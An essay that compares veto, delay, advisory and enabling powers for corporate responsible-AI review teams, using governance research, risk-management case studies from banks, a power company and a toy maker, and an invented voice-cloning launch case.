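# Whether responsible-AI teams should be able to block releases or only advise on them

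## What it means to block, to advise and to enable

Companies that build artificial intelligence employ people to judge whether a product or model is safe and fair enough to offer users. Their teams have names such as ethics, responsible AI, safety and preparedness. Here, "responsible-AI team" means any of these teams, because they all assess the harms that the company's own AI might cause. A release makes a product or model available to users. Many companies first make it available to their own staff, which is called internal release.

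Some people in the field want a responsible-AI team to be able to stop a release on its own authority when it finds a problem. Others want the team to write standards, do research and organise disagreement, but leave release decisions to executives.

### What the teams do and where they sit

Responsible-AI teams do much of their work well before a launch date. They write the rules that product groups follow, train engineers, build tests, attack products to see how they break (red teaming) and review particular launches. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, borrows a division of risk work from banking and lists the policies, templates, taxonomies, training and advice that supporting staff produce. He says the same staff should also monitor the product and research groups and challenge how they handle risk.

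Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) shows how this works at scale. The company's president and chief technology officer lead a council of vice presidents from across the business. Below them, division leaders work with "champions" inside the product groups. A central Office of Responsible AI handles sensitive cases, and a red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025. An employee planning a launch answers a few factual questions, which determine the requirements that apply. Microsoft reviews a launch more closely if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features before release, and more than 450 cases under the closer procedure. The pre-release reviews averaged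 roughly ten every working day, so reviewers have limited time for each.

Elsewhere, the work is spread across different departments. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), based on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy staff, found that half of the staff working on AI governance, a wider field that includes the AI a company buys, sat in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. In later IAPP research, reported in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance*, 67% put primary responsibility with the privacy function, though the IAPP concedes that surveying privacy professionals skews the result. The choice of department matters because it determines whom the reviewer reports to. A reviewer in the legal department reports to the company's top lawyer, while a champion inside a product group may well report to the person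 whose launch is under review.

Eleven of the twelve panellists in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* (RAI means responsible AI) favoured some mix of central and local management, typically with a central team setting standards and business units applying them. The article also warns that a central team without clear decision rights will have "the responsibility but none of the authority" it needs.

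### The powers a team can hold

Blocking power, or a veto, is the authority to stop a release without being overridden by anyone involved in shipping the product. If a chief executive has promised the product to investors and can reverse the team's refusal, the team has less than a veto, whatever the company calls it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) similarly ask who can stop a system, and they do not count recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing concerns.

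Delay power is authority to hold a release for a set time, or until someone answers a stated concern, but not to forbid it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) mentions it as a lesser alternative for a board that cannot veto. Its value depends on the company's schedule. A two-week delay matters little in a quiet month but a great deal if the chief executive is due to show the product on stage.

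An advisory team gives an opinion on a release, and the decision-maker may reject that opinion. Amazon's framework for its most capable models, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), works roughly this way, with evaluators reporting to senior leaders who decide whether to go ahead.

An enabling function is further from the decision. The team helps product groups build safely through frameworks, tools, research and organised disagreement, such as asking colleagues to argue against a launch before executives decide on it. It does not rule on releases. The IAPP uses "enabling function" more loosely, to mean AI governance that helps a business reach its goals.

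Escalation means passing an unresolved objection to a higher decision-maker. An override is a decision by someone more senior to proceed despite the team's objection. Escalation may end in an override, but the higher decision-maker may also agree with the team, so an adviser who can escalate gets a second hearing.

Few teams fit one label. Within a few months, the same people may write the standard, advise on one product and hold up another.

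### Five parts of authority

The labels "can block" and "only advises" leave most of a team's power unspecified. Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board into dozens of choices, and five of those choices largely determine what a review team can stop.

The power to block releases depends first on which releases the team covers. A team that can veto only new models cannot stop a risky feature built on an old one. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, a broad remit turns the central team into a bottleneck, while a narrow one lets risks through in projects that nobody classed as AI. A company can also word a veto so that it can never be used. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about outside supervisors, describe a stop authority that exists on paper but whose listed triggers never apply.

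A team's influence also depends on when it gets involved. If it first sees a product three days before launch, it can only say yes or no, but at the design stage it could ask for a different safeguard. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond properly to an emergency. Sometimes the company does not ask at all. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

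It also matters whether the product ships or waits if the team says nothing by the deadline. An overworked team will slow releases down if each one needs its signature, and will miss problems if releases go ahead unless it objects. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or majority can bias a board towards inaction, and if silence counts as consent, the product then ships. Colleagues may also mistake silence for approval. Some product managers interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) did nothing about responsible AI themselves because they believed other teams were handling it; one was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

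When people argue about vetoes, they usually have in mind who can override the team and on what terms. Those terms can be demanding. For example, Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's directors might reverse an ethics board's decision only with the same voting majority that the ethics board reached. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a written record naming whoever overrode the warning.

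Last, the team's power depends partly on who can appoint and dismiss its members. Schuett and colleagues note that senior management can disband an internal board at its discretion, and they doubt that such a board could ever legally bind the company. An outside board may not solve the problem. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes that such a board's value depends on its ultimate authority and on whether others can dissolve or overrule it. Schuett and colleagues would at least forbid removing members for the substance of their decisions.

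Companies often leave these points vague. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) found that professionals often do not know how much decision-making power each role in AI development has. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, recommends that companies establish defined roles, escalation pathways and explicit decision authority, which suggests that many still lack them.

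### Formal and effective authority

A team's charter can include all five parts, which together make up the team's formal authority. The team's effective authority is what happens when it objects. Economists have a standard explanation for why the two can differ.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing, and either may fail. When the superior knows the answer, she picks the project she prefers. When only the subordinate knows, she approves his proposal, because her own choice would probably be worse. So if an executive has time to understand one launch in five and the review team under her understands nine in ten, the team settles 0.8 × 0.9,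 or 72%, of the cases without any formal authority.

This depends on the executive and the reviewers wanting broadly similar things. An executive who thinks the reviewers care nothing for the business has less reason to defer to them. Overload and urgency increase the subordinate's real authority, and launch schedules create plenty of both. But the model has only one subordinate, while a release has at least two, because the product group is also making a proposal. A hurried executive may approve the launch rather than accept the objection. The same logic applies to a team with a veto. If it reviews ten launches a day and knows only what the product groups tell it, the team has the formal power to refuse, but the people who fill in the forms have much of the effective control.

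An adviser whom executives always follow can therefore stop more than a team whose veto is never used. But both records are hard to interpret. A veto may go unused because product groups fix problems in advance to avoid it, or because the team is afraid to use it. Executives may always follow an adviser because they respect it, or because it objects only when it expects to win. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact", and they also refuse to treat the number of stops as a score. They find it most informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before any stop was needed. That seems the better measure for both advisers and blockers, although it requires a company to record its challenges.

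### A launch due on Friday

An invented case shows what the three designs change. A company plans to release a voice-cloning feature on Friday. The user uploads half a minute of speech, and the software reads any text aloud in that voice. To stop people from cloning strangers' voices, the user must also speak a random sentence, and the software checks that the two voices match. On Tuesday, testers make 1,000 attempts to clone a voice without its owner's consent, and the safeguard fails in 40 of them, or 4%.

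The test cannot show whether 4% is tolerable. With 1,000 attempts, the true rate probably lies between about 3% and 5%. An impostor who can keep trying has an even chance of getting through within seventeen tries, if each try is independent of the last. The case for releasing is that the first customers include patients who are losing their speech to illness, and a hospital contract starts on Monday.

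Suppose the team can block the release and its head makes the decision. She has the test results and the arithmetic about repeated tries, but she knows only what the product group has told her about the hospital contract. If she refuses, the vice president in charge of the product cannot ship on Friday. He can repair the safeguard and ask again, perhaps after limiting each account to three tries, which cuts the impostor's chance on any one account to about 11%. If she only had the power to delay, she could hold the feature for two weeks, and then he would decide. With the power to block, she is accountable for refusing, including for the patients who wait, and for approving. If she clears the feature at 4% and fraud follows, the vice president can say that she signed off on it.

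If the team only advises, the vice president decides whether to release. He reads the team's memo alongside the sales forecast and the contract, so he has the wider view, but he also has the strongest reason to want the launch. If he ships on Friday against the memo's advice, he overrides the team. The head of the team can escalate to the chief executive on Thursday, before the launch, if the charter allows it. The vice president is responsible for the release, and the team is responsible for measuring correctly and warning him in time, in words he can understand. This division of responsibility holds only if the memo is kept, because without it he could truthfully say he consulted the team while leaving out what it advised.

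Now suppose the team only supplied the test and the standard. In the spring it published a rule that no more than 1% of unauthorised attempts may succeed, along with the software to check. The product group's own engineers run the check on Tuesday and get 4%. The product manager decides what to do, possibly with nobody to explain what a 4% rate means when someone can try seventeen times. She may fix the safeguard, or she may argue that the standard was meant for a different sort of product. The product group is responsible for the release, while the team is responsible for its tools. If the test used clean studio recordings and attempts with noisy phone audio succeed far more often, the team is responsible for that failure.

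This third design can turn into the first, depending on how the company's release software applies the standard. If the software rejects anything above 1%, the team has in effect blocked the feature months earlier, without having seen it. If the software only prints a warning, the team is advising.

The charter also doesn't determine which company ships on Friday. Where the team only advises, the vice president may never have overruled a written objection, so he holds the feature back. The head of the team with the veto may never have refused a launch, and by Thursday evening she has accepted 4% as good enough for a limited trial.

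## The case for letting the team block a release

*Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022), a column for chief executives by a consultant and two co-authors, argues that a company's AI committee should hold a veto and that its head should "sign off on every A.I. project", as a bank's chief risk officer would. Practitioners at a workshop described in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova and colleagues, 2020) wanted vetoes at many levels, from individual employees to investors, because sometimes a product should not use AI at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's rules for dangerous models contained no veto points. He would have required all four groups involved in the decision, up to the board of directors, to agree to any risky release.

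### Four arguments for a veto

The vice president in the voice-cloning example gains from a Friday launch. The people whose voices strangers might clone are mostly not his customers, and they may never learn which product was used. Even if he is honest, he may read a 4% failure rate generously. The argument is that a release should therefore need the consent of someone who does not profit from it. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, asks at a minimum for "people without a conflict of interest involved in the decision", although people can be involved without being able to refuse. Mowshowitz thinks a veto would have prevented the failed launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could only advise and the people deciding were under political pressure. Nobody can know whether the engineers would have resisted the same pressure. The conflict of interest is a reason not to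 let the vice president decide alone, but a weaker reason to choose the responsible-AI team, whose members also depend on the company for their pay. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2021) notes that research oversight committees often include at least one outsider, whom the organisation cannot pressure in the same way.

The case for fixing a rule in advance is that a company has more reason to loosen its limits when a rival launches first. Suppose the company adopted its 1% limit for the voice check in the spring, and a competitor releases its own voice cloner in the autumn. Waiting now puts the company at a greater disadvantage, but the safeguard is no better than it was, and an executive who can reopen the limit that week has a strong reason to do so. Schuett and colleagues note that Google announced it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take after OpenAI released ChatGPT.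 If reviewers can refuse anything above the limit, and only the board of directors can change the limit, the company is much less likely to loosen it quickly in response to a competitor's launch.

Google has used a rule of this kind to keep its services reliable. If engineers promise that a service will work 99.99% of the time, the remaining 0.01% is its "error budget", as O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* (site reliability engineering) explains. That is about 4.3 minutes in a 30-day month. Developers may use up the budget on risky launches, but once it is gone they stop releasing new features for the rest of the month. According to TechBeacon's *SRE in practice*, this can work without a separate reliability team if the developers and the product's owner follow the rule. So the argument from rivalry mainly supports a binding rule, and supports a team with a veto only where product groups would otherwise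 break that rule.

A veto can also improve products that the team never blocks. Engineers who expect reviewers to reject a 4% failure rate have a reason to test for it in the spring rather than three days before launch, because a better voice check might take a few weeks. But engineers may learn to avoid the review. Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering describes how developers who face launch reviews soon have fewer "launches" and more "flag flips", which switch on code already in the product. Mowshowitz worries that developers might adjust a model until it technically passes the company's tests while the danger remains. This argument for a veto therefore holds only if the test is hard to pass without fixing the problem.

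The remaining argument is that an advisory team could prevail in most disputes and still be overruled on the launch that matters most. An executive will usually accept a delay that barely affects the business, so a veto adds nothing in those cases. She has the most reason to reject the team's advice when a delay would badly hurt the business, and she probably will if she faces no consequences for doing so. Those delays tend to involve the biggest launches and the most capable models, which can also do the most harm.

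Candelon and colleagues see this weakness in an outside AI council that Google set up in 2019 and dissolved after eight days. Among other problems, it was unclear which executives would act on its recommendations. Some of its members also drew strong objections, so its collapse is weak evidence about whether advice works. And a company can make advice hard to ignore without granting a veto. Candelon and colleagues want the committee to be able to publish its recommendations and whether the company followed them.

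### "Dial E for Ethical Enforcement"

The most elaborate recent case for a veto concerns the military use of AI research. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, March 2026) is addressed to universities, funders, conferences and the online repositories that host models. It argues that AI research has produced plenty of ethics statements and impact assessments but has given almost nobody the authority to stop a harmful use, so everyone involved can deny having been in control. It proposes a veto with three properties.

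The veto should apply at decision points and not restrict knowledge. For example, a committee could stop a university from licensing a facial-recognition system to a police force, but researchers could still study and publish. Sahoo and colleagues compare this with nuclear controls, which restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry. But they depart from this distinction in their own model grant condition, which requires a committee to review work on autonomous systems before publication.

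For an AI company, a decision at release may come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before public release does not adequately manage the risks. A veto over release does not stop the company's own staff from misusing a model or a thief from copying it.

The veto should also be binding. In one sample charter, five of a committee's eight members can stop a project. They must give written reasons, and they act in response to conditions defined in advance, such as use in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers can appeal to a separate board, and the committee reconsiders every veto once a year.

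Finally, Sahoo and colleagues want penalties for violations, such as an institution's loss of funding, to apply automatically, without a new decision each time. Yet their procedure for accepting grants gives the committee 30 days to decide and treats a failure to decide as permission, so the grant would go ahead if the committee were too divided or overworked to decide in time.

They also offer a small mathematical model. If *n* people or offices share a decision, and each coordinates with the rest with probability α, the enforceable share of responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, that is about 13%. They model competition separately. Each institution chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1 to maximise

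β(1 − *r*)*r̄* + γ*r* − κ*r*²

where *r̄* is its competitors' average restraint, β the advantage gained from military work, γ the prestige of appearing ethical, and κ the cost of restraint. When every institution makes the same choice, restraint settles at γ/(2κ + β). The default values are 0.3 for γ, 0.6 for κ and 0.8 for β, which give 0.15. Multiplying 0.15 by the 13% shows that even complete ethics paperwork prevents only about 2% of the harm.

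With a veto, the model sets the enforceable share to 1 and restraint to whatever level the veto enforces. If someone enters 0.8 for restraint, the veto prevents 80% of the harm because the equations assume it does. The model makes the argument clear, but it isn't evidence that a real veto would work.

### Three precedents, all backed by law

Sahoo and colleagues cite nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls as evidence. None of these is a veto that an organisation gave its own staff and could revoke, so it is unclear how far each supports a veto inside a company.

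The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and can refuse to find a state compliant. Sahoo and colleagues note that nine states now have nuclear weapons, while some models had predicted 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. They credit the lower number partly to automatic consequences, in which violations led to referral to the UN Security Council and then to sanctions without further political negotiation. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* says that although the agency's statute repeatedly uses the word "shall", reporting is automatic only in theory, because inspectors have to steer their reports through "treacherous political waters".

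The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, but reporting the breach to the Security Council took a separate resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The board did not pass that resolution until September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, diplomats told Al-Monitor for *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The inspectors also do not work for the governments they inspect, so the nuclear precedent supports an outside regulator far more than a team of employees.

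Research ethics boards are a closer match. American universities and hospitals commonly run their own institutional review boards, and researchers covered by the federal rules need a board's approval before starting a study on human subjects. *Review by institution*, a Food and Drug Administration rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets an institution's officials reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. The board's refusal is therefore final inside the institution. But Sahoo and colleagues concede that these boards consider only risks to the people in a study, have no say over how others use the findings, and can fall under their institution's influence. A responsible-AI team would have to judge many of the wider harms that the boards leave out.

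American arms-export rules let the government refuse a licence, but they also create a power of refusal inside the company, which Sahoo and colleagues overlook. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Empowered official* (2022) describes an employee with management or policy authority who can sign licence applications. This person may look into any aspect of a proposed export, check that it is legal, and refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse". The provision, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) traces to 1993, is a good precedent for protecting an employee who says no. But the official's job is to check legality, which is narrower than harm, and the definition does not prevent a company from appointing a second official who will sign.

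These two examples show that employees can hold a veto against their own employer, but in both cases the law created the veto and the employer cannot abolish it. An institution without a working ethics board can lose its federal research funding, and a company that deliberately exports without authorisation risks prosecution. An AI company that grants a veto in its own policy can withdraw it by rewriting the policy. Schuett and colleagues add that a contract with an outside board would not entirely solve this, because the worst legal consequence of defying the board would be liability for breach of contract. A company can still copy the one-way approval rule and the right to refuse without punishment, which would make an override harder and more visible, though not illegal.

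### Objections and replies

Critics expect reviewers with a veto to block too much, because a harmful approval is easy to trace to them, while patients who needed a blocked voice cloner will probably never hear of the reviewers. An error budget partly answers this objection by changing what counts as success. O'Reilly explains that Google's reliability engineers no longer aim for zero outages. They share an allowance for failure with the developers, and both groups want to use it to launch quickly. A responsible-AI team could likewise enforce a 1% limit on a product's failure rate and get no credit for reducing it to 0.1%. This approach suits harms that a company can count and is willing to tolerate openly. Few executives would sign a document allowing a set number of frauds a month, and the team would have no monthly figure to track for a catastrophe that has never happened.

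Speed is a more practical problem. Kovrr's *What an AI Risk Committee Can Do That a Manager Cannot* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells risk-management products, argues that a committee that meets monthly cannot approve releases that ship weekly, and that product groups will bypass it. Sahoo and colleagues call a review of 30 to 60 days modest, which may be true for research that takes years, but a product group that ships weekly would make at least four releases in that time. Candelon and colleagues argue that a stronger and more credible board is less likely to become a bottleneck, but they give no evidence.

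Releases should be sorted by risk so that only some need full review. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* suggests that the power to halt a launch may suit only sensitive projects with wide effects, and describes an expedited route in which a single member can clear a routine case or send it to the full committee. Automated checks could handle much of the rest. Someone could still classify a dangerous release as routine, so the team needs the right to pull a case back for full review.

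Approval may also make the product group careless. Schuett and colleagues warn that teams that rely on an ethics board may assess risks less thoroughly themselves, which is especially dangerous when the board has time only for a quick check. They recommend communicating expectations clearly and creating suitable incentives. In Candelon and colleagues' more specific approach, the committee names people on the project team who will answer for each risk before the project starts, and top management remains accountable for the result. The rule for research ethics boards also helps. If the team's approval only removes one obstacle, the vice president still has to decide whether to launch and cannot treat the approval as a guarantee.

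A veto can also be too drastic to use. Someone whose only power is to stop the company's largest launch of the year may save it for an emergency and never find a case that seems bad enough. Executives may also hire someone they expect to be agreeable for a job that carries an important veto, when a sharper critic without one might have found more problems. Protection from retaliation makes refusal less risky for the individual, and *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* suggests keeping members' individual votes anonymous. Smaller powers also help, such as clearing a product on condition that the developers fix a stated fault. Mowshowitz wants every group to have a "big red button" that halts things in an emergency until people have had time to think, and he stresses that a group can disagree without using its veto. These measures don't fix the hiring problem, which depends on who makes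 the appointment.

The objection about mandate is harder to answer. Shareholders and directors give executives, not reviewers, the job of weighing revenue, customers and risk. Sahoo and colleagues consider a similar complaint, "Who appointed these veto committees?", and propose elections, fixed terms, public meetings and leadership by affected communities. Those remedies might suit a university, but a company is unlikely to hold public meetings about an unreleased product.

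A simpler option is for a company's directors to delegate the power and define its limits. TechTarget reports that the software company BlackLine gives its AI governance committee the final say on some questions. If the directors have set a limit of 1% and the reviewer reports that the voice cloner is at 4%, she makes no commercial decision when she blocks it. But new products often create risks that no existing standard covers. She then has to weigh the patients who need the feature against the people who might be defrauded with it, and knowing how to run the test does not give her special authority to decide. The executives have a mandate from the company's owners, but the people at risk of fraud did not choose them either.

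## The case for a team that advises and enables

Supporters of an advisory team think that engineers make most of the important choices long before anyone asks whether to launch, and that reviewers are more involved in those choices if they give up the power to block releases. This argument does not depend on executives deciding well.

Consultancies favor teams that advise and enable. Bain tells executives to stop asking legal and risk staff "Can we launch this?" and to ask them how to launch instead. Boston Consulting Group published an article titled *At Financial Institutions, Risk Should Be Everybody's Business* (Grasshoff, Fell and colleagues, 2025). Both firms sell advice on the subject, so their articles show only that people hold this view. Researchers who followed risk managers inside banks, a power company and a toy maker provide better evidence, although none of them studied AI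 releases.

### Why a team might do better without a veto

On this view, whoever builds a product should own its risks, because nobody else makes enough of the decisions. The finance economist René Stulz argues that people take risks all over a bank, so risk management cannot succeed unless those people have the right incentives and culture. The voice cloner's engineers likewise decide how much speech a user must upload, how many tries an account gets and what the logs record, and a reviewer will see only some of this. *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer* (Mikes, 2014) describes a toy company whose risk team told project managers that it existed "to make you shine" and that "whether you fail or succeed with the project is your responsibility."

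A manager who hears that cannot easily assume that another team has dealt with the problem, as several product managers told interviewers they had. Boyle, DeZoort and Hermanson (2018), in *Risk Management Programs' Effect on Financial Professionals' Accountability and Investment Decisions*, found that risk programmes made finance staff feel more accountable to senior managers, apparently without making them too cautious. But feeling accountable to a boss who wants the launch may not help people outside the company, so the argument depends on Stulz's point about incentives.

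Early choices also matter more than a final yes or no. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds NASA's uncrewed spacecraft, engineers largely knew a mission's risks by the end of the first project meeting, according to Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*. In January, the voice-cloning group could have asked hospitals to confirm each patient's identity instead of relying on software to match two voices. That change would have taken a meeting then, but making it on the Thursday before launch would lose the group the contract. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly describes safeguards at several stages, with models contained during research, tested and monitored during internal use, and protected against misuse after release.

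A team with a veto could also attend the January meeting, so the case for giving up the veto depends on whether having one makes an invitation less likely. The argument is that product managers will show a half-finished design to someone who can only help them, but hide it from someone who can block it. At the Canadian power company that Mikes calls Electroworks, the manager who took over the risk function in 2012 thought that a mandate from the top would weaken him. His chief executive would ask managers how their plans could go wrong, and send him those who had no answer. That way, he said, his function "gets pulled into the business because there is a vacuum to fill". At the toy company, at least fifteen people emailed the risk chief after events such as the Icelandic ash cloud to ask whether those events were in his database.

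These managers came voluntarily, but at Electroworks they also came because the chief executive wanted an answer before she decided, so the adviser relied partly on her authority. Fear of a refusal can also bring engineers in early, as advocates of a veto argue. A fair test would compare similar product groups with and without a veto, but none of these studies does that.

The argument that an advisory team can reach more of a company's work is easier to check. A reviewer who spends two days on each launch can handle about 110 a year. If she instead spends six weeks writing an automated test, every voice product in the company can use it whenever an engineer changes the code. At Electroworks, a risk chief and two staff planned twelve workshops a year and in one year ran sixty. The toy company's three-person team held 23 planning sessions with 19 top managers and more than 200 other employees,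 and these sessions affected 21 business plans. Few teams of three could have reviewed that much work themselves. The drawback is that a mistake in a shared tool reaches every product that uses it.

### Frameworks, research and organised disagreement

A framework is useful when it replaces an argument with a test. The product group says the voice check works well, and the testers say it is unsafe. The company's rule that no more than 1% of unauthorised attempts may succeed does not fully settle the dispute, because it does not specify who makes the attempts, what equipment they use, or how to allow for chance. If a product passes when ten or fewer of 1,000 unauthorised attempts succeed, one with a true failure rate of 1.2% will pass about one time in three.

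A stricter rule could allow only four failures. A product with a true failure rate of 1.2% would then pass less than 1% of the time, but a good product with a true rate of 0.5% would fail more than half the time, so its engineers would want a larger test. The team and the product group can argue about this in the spring, when neither knows which rule will suit them, so that by Tuesday they only have to count the failures.

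Many harms have no natural unit, so Electroworks wrote scales to rate them from one to five. People still disagreed about the ratings, but everyone could see what they disagreed about. Lewis (a pseudonym), the company's first risk chief, gave the example of a 10,000-litre oil spill. A finance manager who remembers that the last spill cost $10 million to clean up rates it a four. An environmental specialist who expects significant local damage rates it a three, and the head of public relations chooses three or four depending on which newspapers would cover it. The senior manager responsible for each kind of harm approved its scale every year.

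Research can change a decision by showing where a risk comes from. In the voice-cloning case, a researcher might re-examine the 40 successful attacks and find that in 36 of them the tester played synthetic speech from another company's software, which needed more than ten seconds to produce the random sentence. A ten-second limit would have stopped all but four of the attacks. She might then time patients at the hospital and find that a third of them also need more than ten seconds because of their illness. The vice president could then apply the limit to the public and let the hospital vouch for its own patients, an option he did not have on Tuesday and that a veto alone would not have given him.

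Electroworks used a cruder measurement in its budgeting. Engineers proposing an investment had to estimate how much risk it would remove, divide that by its cost, and rank their proposals by this "bang for the buck". In an invented example, a $2 million project that removes ten points of risk scores five points per million dollars, while a $500,000 project that removes four points scores eight. The smaller project ranks first, although it removes less risk in total.

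Organising disagreement means making objections a normal part of the procedure. Before Thursday's meeting, everyone involved could write down, alone, whether they would launch and how the launch is most likely to go wrong. Nobody reads the notes until all of them are in, so a junior engineer does not have to contradict the vice president aloud. Electroworks used a version of this in its workshops, where participants voted anonymously, discussed the result and voted again until they agreed. When a group aims for consensus, a lone objection can get lost even if it is right, which is a reason to keep the first notes.

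The company can also appoint someone to argue against launching, perhaps an engineer from another product who gets two days and the full test data to build the case. Her colleagues are less likely to resent her criticism if making it is her job. The role is of little use without access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside research groups would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. Chief executive Sam Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

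Finally, an executive who launches against the team's advice writes down why. A useful record names the objection he rejected and the result that would change his mind, such as five confirmed frauds in the first month. He can still launch on Friday, but a month later his colleagues can check whether he kept to what he wrote.

There is little evidence that such methods improve decisions. IESE Insight, a business school's publication, summarises research on community banks, which found that boards dominated by experts made failure more likely when a bank was growing fast or lending riskily, but not when it kept to safe business. The researchers partly attributed this to experts suppressing other views. The finding supports encouraging dissent on a board, but the researchers did not test written objections or named opponents.

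JPL is a closer case. It lost two Mars missions in 1999, one because engineers had mixed English and metric units. It then hired Gentry Lee, a veteran engineer, to make its confident designers think about what could go wrong. Kaplan and Mikes judge the resulting "culture of intellectual confrontation" effective, and credit reviewers who knew enough to challenge engineers "on their own turf". But those reviewers also influenced whether projects went ahead and how much money went into reducing risks, so nobody can say how much the arguing alone achieved. Kaplan and Mikes also think that a facilitator without technical knowledge, like Lewis at Electroworks, suits companies whose staff can discuss their risks without specialist expertise. The risks of a powerful new AI model can rarely be discussed that way, so an AI company that copied Electroworks's workshops would still need technical experts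 like JPL's to take part.

### Two banks with the same rules

The most direct evidence that advisers can gain influence through tools comes from *How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015), which followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013), a shorter account, calls the banks Saxon and Anglo. The two risk groups had the same influence on paper, but Saxon's group did critical work throughout the bank, while few people noticed Anglo's group outside its own specialities.

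Saxon's risk managers kept looking for important issues they could help with, then built tools, such as a quarterly risk report, to share their expertise. They used business managers' ideas and made sure everyone could understand the results, but kept control of the design. Managers have little use for a tool that experts build alone, but if managers design it, they can leave out whatever embarrasses them. Anglo's group was strong in only some of these skills.

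The two groups had equal formal authority, so it cannot explain the difference between them. That fits Aghion and Tirole's account of real authority. The study did not include a group with much more formal authority, so it does not show that such authority is useless. Influence also does not guarantee safety, because a risk manager whom everyone consults may still give bad advice.

Saxon also combined cooperation with independence. Its risk chief told the researchers that the function he took over was so independent that it was "totally irrelevant", because it wrote criticisms after the event. According to Kaplan and Mikes, some risk managers worked inside the business, while a separate central group checked compliance. They describe the chief's role as devil's advocate, not decision-maker.

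Anette Mikes took part in nearly all of this research, and some of the cases overlap, so the studies are not fully independent of one another. Meidell and Kaarbøe's (2017) study of a global oil and gas company, *How the enterprise risk management function influences decision-making in the organization*, offers some outside support. They found that the risk function's influence on decisions changed as it built its tools. It first had to persuade top management to accept the tools and then get other decision-makers to use the information from them.

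Some people in AI safety have a similar strategy. Neel Nanda, who has led a research team at Google DeepMind, treats a company as a collection of decision-makers. He thinks safety teams have an effect by supporting senior advocates and building up evidence for them to use, according to *80000 Hours Podcast*, a summary of his interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. This depends on having a senior advocate to support.

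### How advisory teams fail

Executives can ignore advice, and past disasters suggest that informing them is not enough. Kaplan and Mikes repeatedly found that decision-makers had warning signs and did not act on them. Before NASA lost the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the people in charge discussed ambiguous but crucial information and carried on. Supporters of advisory teams reply that a discussion should end with named people responsible for acting by set dates. The toy company added a final hour to its planning sessions in which managers had to agree "who is doing what by when", and the sessions produced 136 issues for immediate action. This works for managers who accept that there is a problem but would otherwise forget it. An executive who understands the warning and wants to launch anyway can leave it off the list, and the team can then only escalate.

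Late advice is an easier problem to fix. Bain recommends giving each project a risk partner at the idea stage, and says that a bank that put risk specialists in its product teams had fewer handoffs and delivered faster. The faster delivery shows that the specialists did not delay the work, but not that the products were safer.

An adviser who depends on invitations also has a reason to be agreeable. The toy company's risk chief, whom Mikes calls Hirschman, resisted that pressure. He wrote in a report to the board that the company might miss its targets for the first time since 2005. The finance chief called to say that the target of 11% sales growth was not in danger, and Hirschman replied that consumer sales had grown by only 8% so far. The finance chief still disagreed but let him send the report. It helped that the report had a section for the risk team's own opinions, but the story suggests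 that a less tolerant boss could have stopped him. A company can prevent that by letting the team write to the board without anyone's permission, and by protecting its members from dismissal for their advice, as European law does for data protection officers. It can also give someone outside the product group the final say on the measurements. At Goldman Sachs, the risk chief did not make the trading decisions, but financial controllers, not traders, decided what the bank's holdings were worth. Similarly, the vice president could be allowed to launch at 4% without being allowed to report the figure as 1%.

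Some critics suspect that companies keep safety teams for show. Even a team's good work may do harm if it improves the company's reputation more than its products, because customers and regulators become less vigilant. Reorganisations add to this suspicion. In July 2026 OpenAI reportedly put research and safety under one executive (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team that month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but the company disputes this.

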